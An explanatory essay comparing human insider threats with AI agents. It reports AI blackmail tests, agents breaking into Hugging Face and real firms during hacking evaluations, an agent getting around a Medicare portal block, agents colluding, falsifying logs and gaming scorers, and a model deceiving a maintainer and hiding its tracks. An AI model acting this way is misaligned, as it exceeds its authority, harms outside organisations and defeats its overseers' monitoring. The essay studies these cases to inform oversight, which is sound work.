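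Concern for the owner explains part of the result. Adding a key to a wallet, which is useful only to the owner, raised the reporting rate by about nine percentage points. To explain the effect of money, Cohn and colleagues favour the idea that people dislike thinking of themselves as thieves. In surveys, respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. But they were only imagining the situation, and answers to such surveys don't always match what people do.

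The share of wallets reported is an imperfect measure of how many people are honest. Employees failed to report 60 per cent of the wallets without money, though probably few wanted what was inside, such as a grocery list. Most were probably busy, forgetful or unwilling to write an email. Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, and some of that gap may reflect differences in how people use email. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023, employees sent emails about as rarely as before, but many had kept the wallet safe for its owner, so the original measure had understated their honesty.

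The employees were also partly observed, because the person who handed over the wallet knew who had accepted it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* adds that this person had just set an example by not keeping the money. An insider who finds a flaw in the accounts while alone at night has no witness and no example to follow.

### Bank employees reminded of their jobs

Five years earlier, two of the same economists had used coin tosses to test whether an employer's culture encourages dishonesty. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked roughly half the employees about their work, such as how long they had been in banking, and the rest about their leisure. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth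 about $20, so a person could claim up to $200.

The employees who had answered questions about leisure reported winning about 52 per cent of their tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had answered questions about work reported winning about 58 per cent. With only 60 or so people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of about three percentage points, so a gap of six is suggestive but not conclusive. The economists also tested 133 people from other industries, who did not become less honest when reminded of their jobs.

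In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal said the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts dishonest people. The experiment favours the first answer for this bank, because the economists divided the employees at random and those reminded of their leisure were honest on average. The University of Zurich warned in its summary that the study did not show that bankers in general are dishonest.

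Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 at a bank in the Middle East, offering up to $140. Employees reminded of their work did not report significantly more wins than the others at either bank.

The Asia-Pacific result is the more convincing of the two. Its sample was nearly five times the size of the original one, large enough to detect an effect like the one found in 2014. In the Middle East, the questions about work may not have made employees think about banking. To check, Rahwan and colleagues gave them words with missing letters. Only 2 of the 71 employees who had answered questions about work completed one word as "stock", while 47 chose "clock". Another word, meant to be "broker", often became "cooker", a local term for a stove.

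*Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) has a more favorable title than its results justify. At the Asia-Pacific bank, employees who had been reminded of their jobs and those who had not both reported more wins than an honest group would be likely to get, so some employees in both groups were lying. The excess was small, with averages between 5.2 and 5.6 wins in ten.

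Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks. Only two commercial banks agreed to take part, and many of the others worried about what the study might find. The original researchers replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to agree (Ritter 2019, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*). They said the bank they had tested did trading and investment banking and had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. They also said they had never meant to imply that all banks had a problem.

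Their reply is reasonable, and Rahwan and colleagues had raised the same concern about selection. But it means the 2014 finding rests mainly on one unnamed bank and 80 people from others. FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists the 2019 study as the only attempt to repeat the experiment and marks it as failed. That label is too simple, because the 2019 study tested different kinds of bank in different countries. The effect may be real in some banks, but an employer has no good reason to assume it occurs in its own.

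Real cases are hard to interpret because we don't know how many people had the chance to cheat, but researchers in these studies counted everyone they tested. They could test only the banks that agreed to take part, however, and the banks with the most to hide had the most reason to refuse.

### Common lies and rare betrayals

Far more people will lie about a die roll than betray an employer, so cheating at dice, like being in debt, is a poor way to identify spies. If officers behaved like the students in Zurich, an intelligence service that dismissed everyone who would always claim the maximum could lose about a fifth of its staff, nearly all of them loyal. It might still keep a spy like Ana Montes, who took no money for her spying.

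The method is also too imprecise to detect anything as rare as betrayal. With 389 students, researchers would struggle to tell the results from chance if fewer than about 1 in 20 always claimed the maximum. Detecting a rate of 1 in 1,000, as in the invented intelligence service, would take roughly 800,000 participants. Testing that many people is impractical, but researchers can rerun a test on an AI model far more often.

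Even the larger prizes are tiny beside the $2.5 million that Moscow appears to have paid Aldrich Ames, and people who returned $94 might not turn down a fortune. The lies were also brief. The students in Zurich finished the task in less than ten minutes and nobody asked them about the roll again, whereas Jérôme Kerviel had to keep replacing his false trades and answering questions about them for two and a half years. Some people who would lie once about a roll would probably lose their nerve long before that, but these experiments were too short to show how many.

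## AI systems in an insider's position: tests and incidents

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a test in which it put 16 AI models into simulated jobs and gave them a reason to betray their employer. According to Fortune (2025), the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

In the best-known version, the model managed a company's email, could send messages without approval, and was instructed to pursue a goal such as making American industry more competitive. Emails in the inbox then showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that the same executive was having an affair. VentureBeat reported that leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both a conflict of goals and replacement. In other versions, models leaked secret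 defence blueprints. Some models did harm under only one of the two pressures, and instructing them not to do harm reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to pursue their goals, and Fortune notes that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. An employer can therefore infer very little from the 96 per cent rate about how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

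Critics also objected that a model might recognise such a contrived story as a test and play along. Anthropic had asked one model, Claude Opus 4, to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. The lower rate in supposed tests counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the comparison relies on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, and Anthropic later had reason to regret relying on such statements.

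Anthropic has since reported blackmail rates of about zero for its newer models. It attributed the earlier behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as hostile and anxious to survive, and credited the improvement to training that included explanations of why good conduct is good. The improvement may be real, but the scenario was famous by then, and the newer models' training data may have included descriptions of it. A low rate on this test is therefore weaker evidence than a low rate on an unpublished one.

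### Searching for a planted objective

The blackmail test recorded what models did under pressure, but it could not show whether a model that behaved well had a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to find it. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check the teams' answers, much as captured German records let historians check MI5's conclusions.

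Developers often use a second AI system, called a reward model, to score answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing dozens of invented quirks in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks. It also exploited the rest, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

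Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. They questioned the model, searched the training documents and used interpretability tools on its internal activity, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer can, and did not find it.

The experiment had only four teams and one planted objective, so it cannot give a success rate for audits in general. It was also easier than a real search in one respect, because the training documents openly described the quirks. If a motive arose by accident, the training documents might not describe it. Auditors of a real model also do not know whether there is anything to find, so a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether it has failed.

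### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses a computer to carry out long tasks on its own. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents were insiders only at OpenAI, which had given them access to a shared store of software.

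METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared store as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

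Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model at OpenAI, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks, more specifically, that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not built that check, so a simpler cheat that they had worked out within hours would probably have been enough.

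As they work, agents write out their reasoning in text called a *chain of thought*. METR found that agents recognised in this text that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they tended to help one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

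Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, though the falsifications it found were small trials. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with records, they wrote about fooling the automatic scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. However, METR had to use AI systems to read most of the material and could not rule out having missed more skilful tampering.

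### How OpenAI missed the warnings

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In May, its agents began leaving notes for one another in the shared store, and an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents on the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents in the same test but decided there was no need to stop the test.

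In early July the agents' activity disabled the shared store. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it, then shut it down and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance. Similarly, different people at the FBI had known different things about Hanssen, and nobody had put them together.

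Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. On 16 July it publicly disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents inside its own systems. The agents had gained wide control over part of its cloud infrastructure and, according to Axios, could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the following day.

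### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

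Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four, it recognised that the company's systems were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

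The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into another company's systems and stopped after identifying the company as real. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic revised this judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about harm. Société Générale's staff had likewise accepted Kerviel's explanations without checking them.

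Anthropic's evidence for the change is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record after editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from the record, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely than the original to see signs of a real system.

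### What internal activity added

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity. It said the results for Mythos 5 only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state, or were more confident than that state. Nobody can check this finding against a known answer, because nobody planted a belief in Mythos 5 beforehand, the way Marks and colleagues planted an objective in their model.

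The experiments on Mythos 5's behaviour are therefore better evidence that its explanations were unreliable. In one, the model was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is not fully independent, because the model under suspicion writes that text. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught these kinds of behaviour in its tests.

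Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the problem, a hacking task that could not be solved inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident, it found that the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet.

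### The Medicare portal

The agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were instructed to attack something because they were taking hacking tests. An incident in Australia began with a much more ordinary task. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One agent requested information from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files.

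The files appear to have contained combined statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. The harm seems to have been small, but the case is evidence that agents may exceed their authority when nobody has asked them to hack anything. The breach happened during training, however, rather than while a customer was using the model.

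### When each incident came to light

| Incident | When the AI acted | When the developer or tester found out | When the affected organisation knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
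| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September |
| UK government hacking test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

The Australian government says OpenAI knew about the Medicare access in August but did not report it until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email inbox. That was nearly three months after the access, based on the date given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

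These detection lags are much shorter than Hanssen's 21 years, but an agent can also finish much sooner. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so finding them months later could not limit what the agents did. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had kept full records of the runs but, like the FBI with Hanssen's searches, did not look at them closely until something else gave it a reason to. Its first search also missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe, but it used Claude to review the records that the scan's first stage flagged. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

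### Ten runs in 122

The fifth case in the table comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It is unusually useful because AISI counted all the runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. In 10 attempts (about 8 per cent), an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised and that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

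| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

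Ten cases in 122 runs would fit a long-run rate of between about 4 and 15 per cent if the runs had been independent, but the true uncertainty is greater because they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The 8 per cent figure also comes from very unusual conditions, so it does not show how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI told the agents to solve a hacking challenge, deliberately gave them internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake.

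Rates were very different under other conditions. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That review counted only break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts and attempted deception. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, adding the instructions and software that the company uses for customers reduced agents' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

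A low rate could still produce many incidents. If, hypothetically, one ordinary task in 100,000 went wrong this way, a company whose agents handled a million tasks a day would have ten incidents daily. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary use.

### Harmful actions and hidden motives

There is now strong evidence that some models will take harmful actions that nobody asked for, even after writing that the target is real or that the action is wrong. The evidence that any of them had a lasting hidden motive is much weaker. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. So the agents seem more like a trader who breaks the rules to improve his results than an infiltrator like Ana Montes.

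Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This is the closest that agents in these incidents came to pursuing a goal beyond their assigned task. But the experiments were meant to help other agents pass the same test, and the agents that recruited volunteers often chose ones with little working time left, and so little to lose.

A model can also have a lasting tendency without a secret plan. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. Instead, it broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score. As with the AI system running a business described earlier, the training rewarded cheating, and the agents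 carried the habit into new tasks.

Investigators could have missed a hidden motive, because they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. METR could not question the main model, and its inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. But the agents wrote very openly about cheating and falsifying records. To conceal a larger plan, they would have had to leave it out of their reasoning while being candid about those deceptions. That is possible, but nothing in the published records suggests it.

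In AISI's case, Mythos 5 deceived real people and covered its tracks when one of them grew suspicious. This case is harder to interpret because AISI could not establish how far the model believed these people were part of a fictional exercise.

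## Whether the human record carries over to AI

In the 2026 incidents, AI agents misused access a developer had given them, as Kerviel and Snowden had misused theirs. Some researchers want institutions to use the same methods on AI systems that they use on staff. How well those methods would work depends on which features of the human cases carry over to AI.

### Proposals borrowed from staff security

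Martin and Mercer start from the way employers vet and monitor people. Before an employer deploys a model, the developer's published description of it could serve as a CV, and a body such as AISI could keep something like a criminal record. The debts and suspicious friends that vetting looks for have no direct equivalent, though the nearest may be the model's training data. After deployment, the employer could monitor the model and have models from other vendors check its work, much as colleagues notice one another's odd behaviour.

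They also expect AI systems to accumulate access, as employees do when they change jobs and nobody cancels their old permissions. A system could get more access by telling a manager that it can't do its work otherwise.

Martin used to run CPNI, the British body that collected insider cases. He and Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, and AI has no equivalent of a century of research on human psychology. A method borrowed from personnel security therefore doesn't come with proof that it works.

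Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make a more legal argument in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The official American definitions they cite require authorised access and actions that could damage national security, but not intent to harm. AI models now run on classified Pentagon networks, and in tests they have taken damaging actions such as sabotage. But most of the official texts refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes for finding insiders may not cover models.

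Pistillo and colleagues' claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is too strong, because it depends on a definition that ignores motive. The definition covers both a model that leaks a file by mistake and one that plans a leak, yet an agency would need different defences against them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not repeat in deployment what they did in adversarial tests. They also write that the government has "successfully" dealt with human insiders, which is hard to reconcile with Jack Teixeira's leaks.

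Graves worries most about insiders who influence what an institution believes. Kim Philby ran MI6's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section, so he could steal secrets and also affect how Britain and America understood Soviet spying. A model that selects and summarises reports for analysts would be in a similar position, even if it had no motive.

She wants intelligence agencies to have their own counterintelligence officers for AI, instead of leaving the job to vendors. These officers would track which data each model had read and which reports it had helped to write, and would recheck the model periodically. If a model turned out to be unreliable, they would work out which of the agency's judgements to reopen, since a vendor's patch to the model wouldn't withdraw an intelligence estimate that a president had already read.

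### The hiring analogy

The comparison between AI and new employees came from Rohin Shah, who posts as rohinmshah. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, describes him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) He stressed in the interview that his opinions were his own.

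The DK who answered him with the story of the ten thousand fast workers is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. In his story, the founder of the nonprofit eventually wants to retire and leave the new workers in charge. Meanwhile, some of them join the personnel department, where they help choose and train the next recruits. If they are bad at this, or disloyal, they can bring in more workers like themselves before the founder notices. AI companies face this problem when they use models to help train and test newer models.

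It is less certain who wrote each reply. One, apparently from Shah, was that Kokotajlo overrated ordinary employees, who also flatter and mislead their managers. The response was that this is not fine with people either, since growing nonprofits often drift from their original mission, and much faster workers would make the drift worse. Whoever wrote the first reply agreed that drift happens but did not think it was a massive risk.

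Another commenter thought Claude compared well with people. An employee adding a feature to a program may spend much of the time wondering whether the work will lead to a promotion, whereas Claude's written reasoning is almost all about the task. The commenter also claimed, without having measured it, that people can already read Claude's mind "100x better" than a human's. Somebody else pointed out that as models take on longer tasks, they will have to think further ahead, for instance about whether messy code will cause trouble later.

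Kokotajlo's examples of bad conduct came partly from the experience of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* includes a fair caveat about such experience. Its author often gives models tasks that are very hard or whose results are difficult to check, and lets them run for a long time on their own, which probably makes misconduct more common or easier to see. However, these are also the tasks for which a company would most need to trust a model.

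The two sides also disagree about the standard for judging models' honesty. In a separate exchange, 1a3orn, in *All of 1a3orn's Comments + Replies*, accused Kokotajlo of implying both that models are about as honest as people and that they are much less honest. Kokotajlo said that models need to be unusually honest by human standards and are not. This standard is reasonable for a system that does the work of thousands of people, because a fault that is tolerable in one employee would recur throughout that work.

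### Whether a clean record shows good motives

An employee's clean record is weak evidence of loyalty when the employer rarely catches disloyal employees. The same is true of AI, but a model might also behave well because it has not yet had an opportunity worth taking. Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, describes the problem as distinguishing an aligned system, whose goals are those its developers intended, from one that behaves well only until it can take over. The natural test would be to let the system gain that much power and watch what it does, but that is not an option.

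Unlike the FBI, developers can put copies of a model into thousands of staged situations where it could gain from misconduct, and change one detail at a time. This gives them many more chances to catch a bad model than an employer gets with one officer.

But the number of tests matters less than what they cover. If a model misbehaved in only one task in a million, a developer who ran 100,000 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it misbehaved only when there were clear signs that nobody was testing it, even a billion tests might not reveal the problem.

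Developers also replace their models every few months. Hanssen's 25-year record at least described one man, whereas each new model has had its own training. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may not get the same scrutiny as the original. Kokotajlo jokingly compared successive models to a large family that names all its children Claude. The older siblings' honesty would give an employer some evidence about the youngest, but not a record of the youngest's own conduct.

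In the thread, Shah argued that developers will not have to jump straight from today's models to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They can forecast new risks and adjust their methods as they go, so the last gap, between systems that can't take over and systems that can, should be much smaller. This is a good reason to test every new model thoroughly, but the difficulty remains because at some point a model will have an opportunity that none of its predecessors had.

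No experiment has settled the question, but the human cases and these arguments suggest that a clean record justifies using a model for similar tasks under similar conditions. The record is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with more power.

### What could replace the defector

Most of the famous spies came to light through a source they did not control, such as a defector or a foreign service's file. Such sources existed because someone else knew about the betrayal. The KGB, for example, had to know it had an agent in Washington in order to pay him. If an AI system acquires a bad motive by accident during training, no foreign service will know about it, so no defector or file can expose it.

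The human pattern still applies when someone has tampered with a model. If a foreign state corrupted one, some of its staff would know, and one of them might defect. Martin and Mercer treat outside influence as one of the main differences among insiders, both human and AI, and it matters a great deal for detection.

For an accidental motive, an institution would have to find other sources. The table matches the human sources with their nearest AI equivalents. These matches are inferred from the cases, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

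| What exposed people | Nearest equivalent for AI | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lost agents, or a counterparty who had never heard of a trade | Organisations the model harms, and records outside its control | Nobody may notice a slanted summary |
| A suspicious colleague | A model from another developer that checks the work | It may have the same weakness or be easy to deceive |
| A foreign service's file | Saved versions of the model from different stages of training, with its training data and scores | They contain no description of the motive |
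| An undercover agent posing as a foreign contact | A staged opportunity to misbehave | The model may recognise the test |
| Decrypted enemy messages | Readings of the model's internal activity | The readings may be wrong or incomplete |

The first of these has already worked. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Graves worries about a model that leaves out the wrong report, and that kind of omission has no obvious victim to complain.

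Training records are the closest thing to a foreign archive for AI. A developer suspicious of a model could test earlier versions to find out when a behaviour first appeared, then check what the training was rewarding at the time. OpenAI found in this way that its agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses during training. Training records are harder to interpret than a KGB file that identifies a man as a spy, because they consist of tasks, answers and scores, and somebody has to work out what tendency these produced.

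Using other models to check an AI resembles relying on tips from colleagues, which expose many workplace frauds. Even copies of one model can catch poor work. According to Kokotajlo, a second copy will often say that the first one's code is terrible. But this doesn't show that copies would report an aim they shared, and SOE's captured Dutch radios are a warning that sources may agree because the same enemy controls them. Models from different vendors should be more independent, but developers train them on much of the same internet text.

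The human record doesn't show that betrayal is always discovered eventually. Investigators never identified nearly 200 of the people in the Venona messages, and nobody knows how many spies left no trace. Betrayal by an AI may be easier to discover in the long run, because a developer can store everything a model did and search it years later with better tools, whereas the CIA had no transcript of Ames's lunches with Chuvakhin. But the developer has to store the records where the model can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs.

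### Whether harm would stay within human limits

Many of the limits on human insiders would hardly affect an AI system. A model doesn't need sleep or holidays, can recruit other copies of itself as helpers, and can't be physically imprisoned. But it still needs access, and sometimes a person's cooperation. For example, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project, but a reviewer rejected it.

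Someone replied to Kokotajlo that his founder is in a similar position to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who already runs an organisation too large to supervise personally. They also doubted that workers who think 50 times faster are much more dangerous than a workforce 100 times as large. Large organisations survive thousands of employees who cut corners, so size and speed alone don't determine how dangerous a workforce is.

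The comparison with Google leaves out that Pichai's employees are not copies of each other. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a betrayer. Among 10,000 separate people, about 10 will be betrayers, and almost certainly between 2 and 20. If the 10,000 are copies of one model and all share its motives, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that none are betrayers and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 are. The average is 10 in both cases, but only the copies could all turn on the employer at once.

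This calculation is an illustration, and real copies are not so uniform. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in only 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's test. But more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board before the Hugging Face attack took part in it. They could read one another's messages, so their shared training may not be the main reason so many joined.

An institution can also stop every copy of an AI on its own machines, a power it lacks over people. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert. The last measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose is useful for the same reason. It consists of controls that prevent harm even when a model has passed its tests and evaded monitoring. The Germanwings passengers had no such protection, and the people outside the cockpit who saw the problem in time could not take back control.

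Stopping the copies does not undo what they have already done. If Kokotajlo's workers had helped train their successors, dismissing them would leave the successors in place, just as Jerry Whitworth kept supplying keys after John Walker left the Navy.

### Whether better inspection makes AI easier to trust

Graves points out that an agency can pause a model, copy it and question the copies in ways it could never question an officer. She describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, cheated on a training task. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Someone who read only the model's answer might have missed this.

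Tools that read a model's internal activity may be the best substitute for the decrypts that MI5 used to check its double agents. Abwehr officers did not write their messages for British readers, but a model may expect people to read its answers and written reasoning, and could disguise them. It is less clear whether a model could learn to disguise its internal activity. If a developer rewarded innocent-looking readings during training, the model might learn to produce them whatever it was planning. This is an inference from how training works, but it is a good reason to keep some inspection tools out of training.

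Inspections that miss a problem can also do harm. Ana Montes looked safer after she passed a polygraph, and Madoff told investors that the SEC had examined him. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a tool detects 60 per cent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, but a developer who assumed the tool caught everything would put it at zero. The result is useful, but a 4 per cent chance may still be too high to justify giving the model control of a power grid.

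The 60 per cent is invented, but developers can try to measure the real figure by planting goals in models, as Marks and colleagues did, and counting how many the inspectors find. Few employers have ever been able to check their methods against known answers, so such tests are the strongest reason to think AI could become easier to trust than people. The main objection is that a goal nobody planted may be harder to find.

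Better inspection may also give an institution reasons to distrust a model that looks good from outside. Graves thinks that being able to inspect AI raises the standard institutions should meet, because an institution that could have looked inside a model and did not will find that failure hard to defend later. She does not think that the ability to inspect AI makes it safer by default.

### What the two opening arguments still need

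Institutions give power to people whose minds they can't read, and only a small share of those people seem to betray them seriously. The human cases support this premise of the argument from ordinary reliance well. Herbig's figures imply that roughly 1 in 2.7 million Americans with clearances began spying each year and was later found out. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be small.

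That rate describes people, who have families and reputations and can go to prison. No comparable figure exists for AI. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs and Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, but both figures come from hacking tests, which were run under very different conditions. Anyone who argues that we can trust models because we trust staff therefore needs separate evidence that models rarely misbehave in ordinary work, or that controls stop them when they do. Experiments with planted goals offer some early support for Shah's view that such controls will work better on AI than on people.

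The human cases also support part of the argument from long betrayals, because they prove that an insider can look loyal for 20 years and that weak checks do little to distinguish that person from honest colleagues. But they can't show how often training gives an AI a lasting hidden goal. Spies had debts, beliefs and grievances, and how common these are among officials is no evidence of what happens when a developer trains a neural network.

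The argument also needs evidence that a model with such a goal would hide it well. Martin and Mercer expect this in their RUSI commentary because, they argue, AI systems can take in more information than people and are better at spotting patterns in it. This is plausible but remains a prediction. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote openly about cheating, although more capable models might be more discreet.

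Shah and Kokotajlo largely agree that the good behavior of current models is weak evidence about scheming. They disagree mostly about later systems, and more cases like Hanssen's would not resolve that disagreement. It would be more useful to know whether hidden goals become more common as models grow more capable, and whether inspectors can still find the ones researchers plant.
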